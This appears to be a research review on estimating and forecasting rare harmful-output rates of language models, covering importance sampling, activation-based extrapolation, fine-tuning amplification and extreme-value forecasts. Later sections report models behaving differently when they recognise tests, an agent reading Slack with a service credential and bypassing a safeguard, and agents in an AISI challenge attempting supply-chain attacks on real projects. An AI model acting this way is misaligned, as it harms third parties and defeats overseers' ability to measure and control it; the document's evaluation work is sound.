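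In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and a classifier decided whether the result was toxic. Plain sampling estimated the probability of a toxic continuation at 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of Weighted Ensemble had a standard deviation between runs of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself. Plain sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples to be as precise. This factor understates the benefit, because Weighted Ensemble returned zero in only about 3% of runs, while plain sampling would return zero in 84% of runs of the same size.

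Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. The spread of its estimates implies that it was less precise than plain sampling, with each sample giving as much information as about 0.6 plain samples. A method that needs fewer samples than plain sampling on one set of queries may therefore not do so on another.

A second test used harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run. For requests with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied by 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points between runs, while estimates from 1,024 plain samples would vary by 0.50 and 0.60. For a request with a failure rate of 0.25%, the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied by 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for plain sampling. These figures come from only five runs each, but they fit the general rule that special methods help little when failures are common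 enough to count.

### Extrapolating from activations

Research on estimating these rates in language models largely began with a 2024 comparison by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They estimated how often small language models, given random inputs, would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. One method, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token. The other, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token, even if no sampled input did. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods outperformed plain sampling.

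In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited this benchmark and found problems with both approaches. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and estimated zero. The main extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial activations. This wrongly treats the two parts as independent, and the estimates came out too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

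Their own method applies adaptive splitting to activations, which are lists of numbers and so are easy to alter slightly. It scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest competing token. The method starts from a smooth distribution fitted to real activations, so its estimates are only as good as that fit. It may also find activations that no text could produce.

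Comparing these methods requires a way to score an estimate of a tiny probability. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite if the estimate is zero. To get round this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

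$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally at one in 100,000 and at one in a billion. The loss is proper, so reporting an honest estimate minimizes the expected loss. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes guessing too low relative to guessing too high. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 2.96. With α = 2, the loss is 1.40 for the high estimate and 6.70 for the low one.

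The best method depended on the exponent α. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on two of the three small models and tied with extrapolation on the third. With α = 2, extrapolation did better because its estimates tend to be too high. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

All of this evidence comes from models with one to four layers, inputs made of unrelated tokens, and single-token failures. In later work, summarised by Parulekar and Liu, the Alignment Research Center calculates the probability of rare outputs without sampling, but so far only for untrained networks with random weights. These methods are still far from estimating how often a full-size model gives a harmful answer.

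### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

When developers fine-tune a model to avoid a failure, the differences between the original and fine-tuned versions show how to bring the failure back. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses those differences to measure how often the failure occurs. In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. In two thousand answers, the base model usually produces no failures, and neither does a version fine-tuned for security. The rule of three then gives both models the same upper limit of 0.15% on their failure rates, which does not show whether the fine-tuning helped.

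The method combines the two models' token probabilities:

$$\log p_a=\log p_{\text{base}}+a\,\bigl(\log p_{\text{base}}-\log p_{\text{tuned}}\bigr)-\log Z_a$$

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting *a* to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values go past the base model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, which makes failures more common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises almost linearly with *a*. Earlier in 2026, Pernice and Aranguri had proposed measuring the rate at several points on such a line and extending the line down to the model of interest. In the token example, four points with 4,096 answers in total gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that took 87 times as many answers. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to luck.

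ALE needs labels at only one point. To choose it, the method samples some answers at each setting and measures how far their distribution has moved from the base model's, which takes no labels. From this it estimates where the failure rate stops rising steadily. In the example, it picked *a* = 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 answers there were failures, or 12.1%. The slope of the line comes from the same 124 failures. For each one, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as *a* increases, and the average over the failures estimates the slope *s*. The estimate at another setting *b* is then

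$$\hat P(b)=\hat P(4.5)\,e^{(b-4.5)s}$$

If *s* were 1.9, the estimated rate would be 23 in a million for the base model and 3.5 in a million for the fine-tuned one. Over this distance, a slope 10% too steep would make the fine-tuned model's estimate almost three times too low. A bend in the line would have a similar effect without widening the calculated interval.

In 41 comparisons with independent direct measurements, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Each estimate used at most about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Accuracy within a factor of three is enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to show that an update halved the rate.

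### How the estimates go wrong

These methods can give a precise-looking number that is far from the truth. The problem is most serious when the proposal hardly ever produces one kind of failure. In the importance-sampling example, suppose the model also gives a second kind of dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, but the proposal gives it only once in a million. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. About 999 out of 1,000 tests with 1,000 samples each will contain no failures of the second kind, and will give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 with a narrow interval. In the remaining test, a single sample with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%. These rare high estimates make the method correct on average, but a single test will almost always underestimate the failure rate.

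Liu and colleagues showed the problem by widening the definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples. Under the new definition, the true rate was 2.89 in 10,000. Samples from the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 1.21 in 10,000, because its proposal was aimed at the old definition, while most versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their amplified answers for importance sampling. The weighted estimates were more accurate than extrapolation for short code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, amplification did not always reproduce every kind of failure, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off.

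An evaluator can't detect a missing failure mode from the samples alone. A second proposal, built in a different way, may find other failures. It also helps to draw half of the answers entirely from the original model, because no weight can then exceed 2. Mixing the models at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, keeps every answer possible but puts no useful limit on the weight of a long one.

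Dominant weights are easier to spot. If the proposal gives the second kind of dangerous answer once in 1,000 samples, each such answer has a weight of 0.1, as much as 200 of the first kind together. A test of 1,000 samples contains none of them 37% of the time, which halves the estimate, and three or more 8% of the time, which at least doubles it. The usual check is the effective sample size of the weighted failures:

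$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Together, 200 failures of the first kind and one of the second carry about as much information as four equally weighted failures. A judge's mistake can also let one answer dominate the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags an answer that is as likely under the original model as under the proposal, that answer has a weight of 1 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the rate that the proposal was built to measure.

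The weak point of splitting is the score. A story that will turn toxic may look innocent for its first few sentences, so scoring it for toxicity that early selects the wrong partial answers. When Liu and colleagues used the toxicity score throughout, each sample was worth only 0.38 plain samples, and with random groups it was worth 0.18. The best versions grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations and switched to the toxicity score later. With a poor score, estimates differ widely between runs and many are zero. Random groups returned zero 91% of the time. They also had by far the largest effective sample size in the study's table, so a large effective sample size does not guarantee a good estimate.

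Repeated runs can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, repeated runs for the same token gave similar estimates, but the errors differed widely between tokens. For some tokens, the fitted distribution of activations was wrong in the same way on every run.

Estimates of the smallest rates are hard to check because even very large samples contain few failures. The reference value for the toxic story rests on 13 failures in about a million samples, which gives it a relative standard error of 28%. That error is too large to show which of two methods is more accurate when their average estimates were 1% and 4% away from the reference value. Wu and Hilton's benchmark used 4.3 billion samples per distribution, and a token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times on average. Evaluators can check a method at higher rates, where counting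 is feasible, and then see whether its errors grow as the rate falls. They can also compare any estimate with a plain sample. For example, 5 failures in 3,000 plain outputs would refute an estimate of one in a million, although finding none would not confirm it.

### Access, cost and tested range

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Cost in the tests | Lowest rates and how well tests check them |
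|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 samples per query, plus a pilot | About 1 in 10,000, against 10,000 plain samples |
| RareTrap | Prompts | Responses only | 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations for rates below 10% | About 2 in 10,000, with direct checks in four settings |
| Weighted Ensemble | Outputs | Internal activations for the best versions | 1,024 or 14,336 samples per run | About 1 in 100,000, against 13 failures |
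| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Internal activations and the final layer | Many steps in sequence, but no further runs of the full model | 1 in a billion, against about four failures, in tiny models |
| ALE | Outputs | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | Up to about 1,000 labelled answers, plus unlabelled ones | About 1 in 100,000, against direct counts |

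The choice of method depends first on the evaluator's access to the model. An outside evaluator of a commercial model usually sees only its responses, and RareTrap is the only one of these methods that works with responses alone. Weighted Ensemble can run without internal activations if the evaluator can have the model continue partial answers, though it was less accurate that way. Developers can use any of the methods. ALE is well suited to checking whether fine-tuning made a known failure rarer, because the versions from before and after fine-tuning already exist.

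The resources each method needs are harder to compare, because the studies measure different things. ALE needs fewer labels but runs two models for every token. The extra samples used to choose a proposal matter less when the same proposal is used for hundreds of queries. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 outputs, plain sampling reaches a relative standard error of 10% with about 100,000 outputs. When outputs are easy to generate and a simple rule can judge them, plain sampling may take less work than setting up any of these methods, and it does not depend on a proposal, a score or a straight-line fit.

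## Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its average failure rate. That bound is little help in predicting how risky the worst of the next 100,000 queries will be. A query with a 1% chance of a dangerous answer will usually pass a single test, just as one with a one-in-a-billion chance will. An evaluator can instead estimate each query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour on a single try), either by sampling many outputs or by using a method that needs less compute when failures are rare. The evaluator can then measure how the highest probabilities rise as the set of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is often regular enough to extrapolate to much larger sets.

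### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk:

| Measure | Definition for *n* queries |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among them |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ |
| Aggregate risk | The probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once |

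With elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the aggregate risk is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose one model has an elicitation probability of 0.01% on each of 10,000 queries, while another has 63% on one query and zero on the rest. Both have an aggregate risk of 63%. But the worst-query risk is 0.01% for the first model and 63% for the second, and only the second has any queries above a threshold of 50%. The difference matters if an attacker can find the bad query and send it again.

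### From ten queries to a forecast

All three measures depend on *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that one in *n* queries reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a reasonable estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000). Estimating *Q*(*n*) for larger *n* requires extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

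They then take the ten highest scores and plot the logarithm of each query's rank, as a share of all the queries, against its score. The highest of 1,000 queries has a share of about 1/1,000 and the tenth highest about 10/1,000. Ordinary least squares gives the line

$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

with a negative slope *a*. Solving for the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and converting it back to a probability, gives

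$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

where *c* = −1/*a* and *C* is another constant from the fit. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then −ln *Q* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast repeats that step:

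| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

The measured probability rose tenfold in one step. Repeating that increase directly would give 0.1, then 1, then 10, which is impossible for a probability. Using the double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1.

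The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is *Q*(100,000), or 0.13. To forecast behaviour frequency, the evaluator finds where the line reaches the threshold. Here it reaches 50% at about one query in 47 million. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing common elicitation probabilities from the measured ones and rare ones from the line. In the example, the riskiest 1% of queries alone produce an average of one failure per 20,000 queries of all kinds. The aggregate risk is therefore at least 39% for 10,000 queries and over 99% for 100,000, even though the riskiest query is forecast to fail only 13% of the time.

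### Why the highest scores might lie on a line

The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, compares this theorem to the central limit theorem. Roughly, if the maximum of *n* independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as *n* grows, that distribution must belong to one family, which has three types. One type arises from heavy tails, where extremely high values are relatively common, and another from quantities with a hard upper limit. The third, the *Gumbel* type, arises from many distributions in between, including the normal.

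Far enough into a Gumbel-type tail, raising the score threshold by a fixed amount always keeps roughly the same fraction of the queries above it. If a tenth of the queries above one score are also above a score 0.4 higher, about a tenth of those will be above the score another 0.4 higher. Plotting the fraction of queries above each score on a logarithmic scale against the score therefore gives a nearly straight line.

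Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, which the theorem doesn't establish, and support the assumption with an analogy. As developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works. The theorem also describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail.

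### What the tests found

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking information about that substance. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the risk from the worst query in a deployment set, then compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. To save computation, they usually defined the behaviour as producing one fixed sentence of harmful information, whose probability can be calculated without sampling outputs.

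The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to −ln *p* for all the evaluation queries. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. But only one test of that size fits into 100,000 queries, so this figure is based on at most 76 forecasts (19 substances and four models).

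The size of the evaluation set made a considerable difference:

| Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Mean error, line through the top ten | Mean error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Errors are in orders of magnitude. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the line did no better than the log-normal fit. The line's error was smaller at 90,000 deployment queries, which is odd because that forecast extends further beyond the data. The small number of tests at 90,000 may explain this.

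The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues assume an unbiased method would be too low 50% of the time. But even the exact value of *Q*(*n*) would be too low in about 63% of deployments, because there is only about a 37% chance that none of the *n* queries exceeds it. The line therefore tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error for a release decision.

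The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was larger for behaviour frequency. Its mean error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3.3 and 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The log-normal fit did worse with more evaluation data. A larger sample of ordinary queries cannot correct a curve that has the wrong shape in the tail. For aggregate risk, the mean errors were 1.3 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

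A fixed sentence is a poor substitute for harmful answers, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the worst query's probability of producing the term rose from below 50% in the evaluation set to above 50% at deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing three times out of four.

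These results are less reassuring than they look because the highest estimates are partly due to luck. If 1,000 queries each had a 1% elicitation probability and the evaluator sampled 100 outputs per query, the ten highest estimates would nearly always be 4% or more. The deployment values in this test came from the same kind of sampling, so a forecast could match them even if both were too high.

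The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation set has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

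All the models in these experiments date from 2024. The arithmetic applies to any model, but a newer model's tail may have a different shape, so a developer would need to repeat the checks.

### Forecasts for unseen queries without a line

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used these estimates to forecast the probability that the worst of *n* new queries will exceed a threshold τ:

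$$P(\text{worst of }n>\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

Here *F*(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If 1% of evaluation queries have an elicitation probability above τ, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the worst of 100 new queries will too.

They tested this on their rewordings of harmful requests, randomly assigning 30% to the evaluation set and forecasting the rest. They report that the forecasts were reliable at different thresholds. This was a fairly easy test because, with 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split, so the forecasts were for new wordings of familiar requests.

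The formula also does not extrapolate. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, it gives a probability of zero however many queries the deployment contains, so it cannot replace the line for behaviour that is absent from the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which seems likely, but they did not test the combination.

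### Ten points and an unseen tail

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is twice that range on a logarithmic scale. Even if the true tail is straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten points is typically off by about a third. In the worked example, that error would move the forecast for 1 in 100,000 from 0.13 to about 0.07 or 0.21, not counting any error in the starting point. When Jones and colleagues averaged their behaviour-frequency forecasts over many evaluation sets, the error fell by about half, so much of it came from which queries happened to be in the set, and a developer with only one set cannot reduce it by averaging.

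Fitting to more points reduces this noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may lie on a different line. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the noise from two other sources of error. They show that with ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which is consistent with the bias that Jones and colleagues observed.

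Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line beyond the evaluation data, and too high if they level off. A good fit to ordinary cases can therefore mislead. For example, according to *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, human heights follow a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the mean, and extending that curve underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. Schwarzer and Niekum found that curvature can change along a single tail. Using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they forecast the probability of a harmful word in deployments ten times as large as the evaluation set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

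The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation set contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contained none, while 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 60. No method of fitting the line can correct this error if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

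Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size, and at the worst size it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. These factors are larger than the usual error because they come from each model's worst deployment size and from only 44 evaluation prompts. Still, noise alone would tend to raise such forecasts, so the shape of the tail or missing kinds of prompt probably caused the underestimates. The errors did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

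Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, and they discourage changes that would make it riskier. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that barely altered the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs large sets of scored queries, so it is most useful to a developer who will make many later forecasts from small sets.

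A simpler precaution is to test the forecast on the evaluation data. With 1,000 queries, the evaluator can fit the line to a random 100, check it against the highest score among the other 900, and repeat this with other random splits. Large errors would be a good reason not to extrapolate further. Small errors would support a tenfold extrapolation but give no evidence about kinds of query missing from all 1,000.

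### Users who adapt

The method assumes that deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Ordinary use can drift from that distribution as people find new uses for a model. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a large shift in distribution by drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

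An adaptive user changes the distribution of queries by using each response to choose the next attempt. The number of queries then no longer determines how rare a query the user can find, because a directed search may need only 50 attempts to find one that appears once in 100,000 queries of random traffic. Even unplanned changes in wording help such a user. When Angell and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording, but to 61% in the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

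A search can also find queries outside the original distribution. In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment, no prompt from the mildest family had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password, while the computer-optimised attacks had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. A line fitted to the mild prompts shows how their risk grows with their number, but it doesn't necessarily predict the risk from prompts that an optimiser finds.

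Users also repeat queries that have caused failures. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries causes a failure 13% of the time. A user who finds it and sends it 20 times has a 94% chance of at least one failure. If the user publishes it and it reaches 1% of traffic, it will cause about 26 times as many failures as the riskiest 1% of queries did before.

Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt, and they leave changes in the query distribution to future work. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Updating can account for a new technique once it appears in the traffic, but the technique may succeed before the forecast is updated.

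## Checking what a published result says about real use

Readers of a test on adverse inputs usually want to know how often the system will fail once people are using it. The weighted sum for overall accuracy extends to several conditions, with each condition's failure rate multiplied by its prevalence:

$$\text{failure rate in use}=\sum_i \text{prevalence}_i\times\text{conditional failure rate}_i$$

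The conditions must not overlap, or a drive through snow and fog would count twice. Ordinary inputs need a term of their own.

### When prevalence is the weak link

Suppose a company has tested a driving system on 400 drives in each of three conditions. To find out how common the conditions are, it has also sorted a random sample of 400 customer drives by weather. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals:

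| Condition | Customer drives, of 400 | Prevalence | Failures in 400 test drives | Conditional failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4 | 1.0% (0.4% to 2.5%) | 40 | 10% (7.4% to 13.3%) | 0.10% |
| Snow | 2 | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) | 80 | 20% (16.4% to 24.2%) | 0.10% |
| Low sun | 16 | 4.0% (2.5% to 6.4%) | 20 | 5% (3.3% to 7.6%) | 0.20% |

The three conditions together cause a failure on 0.40% of drives. The standard error of this total would be 0.05 percentage points from chance variation in the failure rates alone, and 0.10 from chance variation in the prevalences alone. The combined standard error is 0.11 points, and the prevalences account for about 80% of the variance.

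Running another 400 test drives in each condition, 1,200 in all, would reduce the standard error by only 5%. Sorting another 400 customer drives by weather would reduce it by 23%, with no further testing of the system. Weather records might reduce it further, since the figure for snow currently depends on two drives.

An evaluator can report a system's failure rate in a given condition without knowing how common that condition is. The same is true of ranking two systems when one fails less often in every condition. If each system is better in one condition, the evaluator can publish the break-even point, the mix of conditions at which both fail equally often. For example, a rival that fails on 15% of foggy drives and 10% of snowy ones is the better choice unless fog is more than twice as common as snow.

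An evaluator can also calculate the highest prevalence at which failures stay within a company's tolerance. If the company accepts one snow-related failure per 1,000 drives, a 20% failure rate in snow is tolerable as long as snow affects no more than 0.5% of drives. That limit falls to 0.4% if the failure rate is at the upper end of its interval. Buyers can compare these limits with how often it snows where they drive, but estimating the number of failures per year still requires a figure for prevalence.

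### Two errors that more cases do not remove

The way people use a system can change after it is tested. If the company expands to a colder region and snow rises to 2% of drives, the weighted failure rate rises from 0.40% to 0.70%, although the system has not changed. Updating the weights corrects this, but it does not help if the snow there is wetter than in the test and the system fails on it more often. Another 4,000 test drives on the old roads would only narrow the interval around an outdated rate.

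The other error arises when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action on 1% of real tasks and 1% of the test tasks it does not detect, but never on those it detects. If it detects 80% of the test tasks, the observed rate will be 0.2%. A million test tasks would measure that rate very precisely, but it would still be a fifth of the rate in real use.

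Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, whose comparison of two OpenAI models appears below, found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes cited the simulated setting as a reason why an attack was acceptable. The test would then overstate the danger, though the stated reason may not be the real one. Astra also claimed to have found flaws that did not exist. For example, it dismissed a file fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters when it had 64.

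Test recognition is also hard to measure. The same researchers' tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about being in a simulation when scanning whole transcripts, so the team began checking each message separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counts of these signs probably underestimate how often models recognise tests.

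### Replaying real traffic

A developer can reduce both errors by testing a new model on recordings of real work. The new model receives a task that a user once gave to an older model, and a judge examines what the new model does. Recent recordings contain the current mix of tasks and fewer of the artificial details that let a model recognize a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a simulation, which uses internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Socket, a security company, gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for misconduct of severity three or higher, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In one flagged case, Astra used a service credential to read Slack messages. In another, it bypassed a safeguard on a production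 system.

If both models ran on the same number of tasks and no task produced two flags, the rates are 6.3 flags per 10,000 tasks for Astra (4.5 to 8.8) and 13.5 for Sol (10.7 to 16.9). Astra's rate is then between 30% and 69% lower, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra, which the total doesn't show.

At rates this low, false alarms could account for most of the flags. A judge that wrongly flagged six of every 10,000 acceptable tasks would produce about 33 false alarms, nearly as many as Astra's total number of flags.

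The denominator also limits the claim, because OpenAI's staff are not typical customers and few of them are likely to be attacking the model. In replay, a new model may also take a step that the old one did not. The recording contains no response to that step, so the tester has to simulate one, which brings back some of the artificial detail.

### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

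The condition was unusual because the challenge was hard, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone.

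Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval assumes that the runs can be pooled, and AISI's own counts are strong evidence against it. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The ten runs therefore divide as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
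|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If all seven models were equally prone to this behaviour, there would be only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs that showed it. The 8.2% therefore depends mostly on how often AISI happened to run each model. The other five models didn't show the behaviour in any of their 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each on average, and a model with no cases in nine runs could still have a rate of up to 28%.

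Even the interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the effective sample size is below 43. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

AISI scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts review all 122, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result, though the review could have missed subtler cases. The evidence supports the claim that this behaviour can happen without anyone asking for it, and that in this challenge it was much more common with Mythos 5 than with the other models. AISI does not claim to know how likely it is elsewhere. There is no estimate of how often the test condition occurs in real use, and hardly any customer uses a model with its filters off.

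### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI then simulated this kind of incident in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The tested models worked on security challenges while another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, played the part of the network and the internet. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. AISI measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the scope of the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

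The number of runs behind these percentages has to be inferred. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios, set aside the ten that most often led Astra out of scope in early tests, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. They ran each scenario five times, which makes 450 runs per model, or 500 with the ten included. Neither total fits exactly, because no whole number of runs out of 450 gives 29.2% and none out of 500 gives 6.3%. A few runs probably dropped out.

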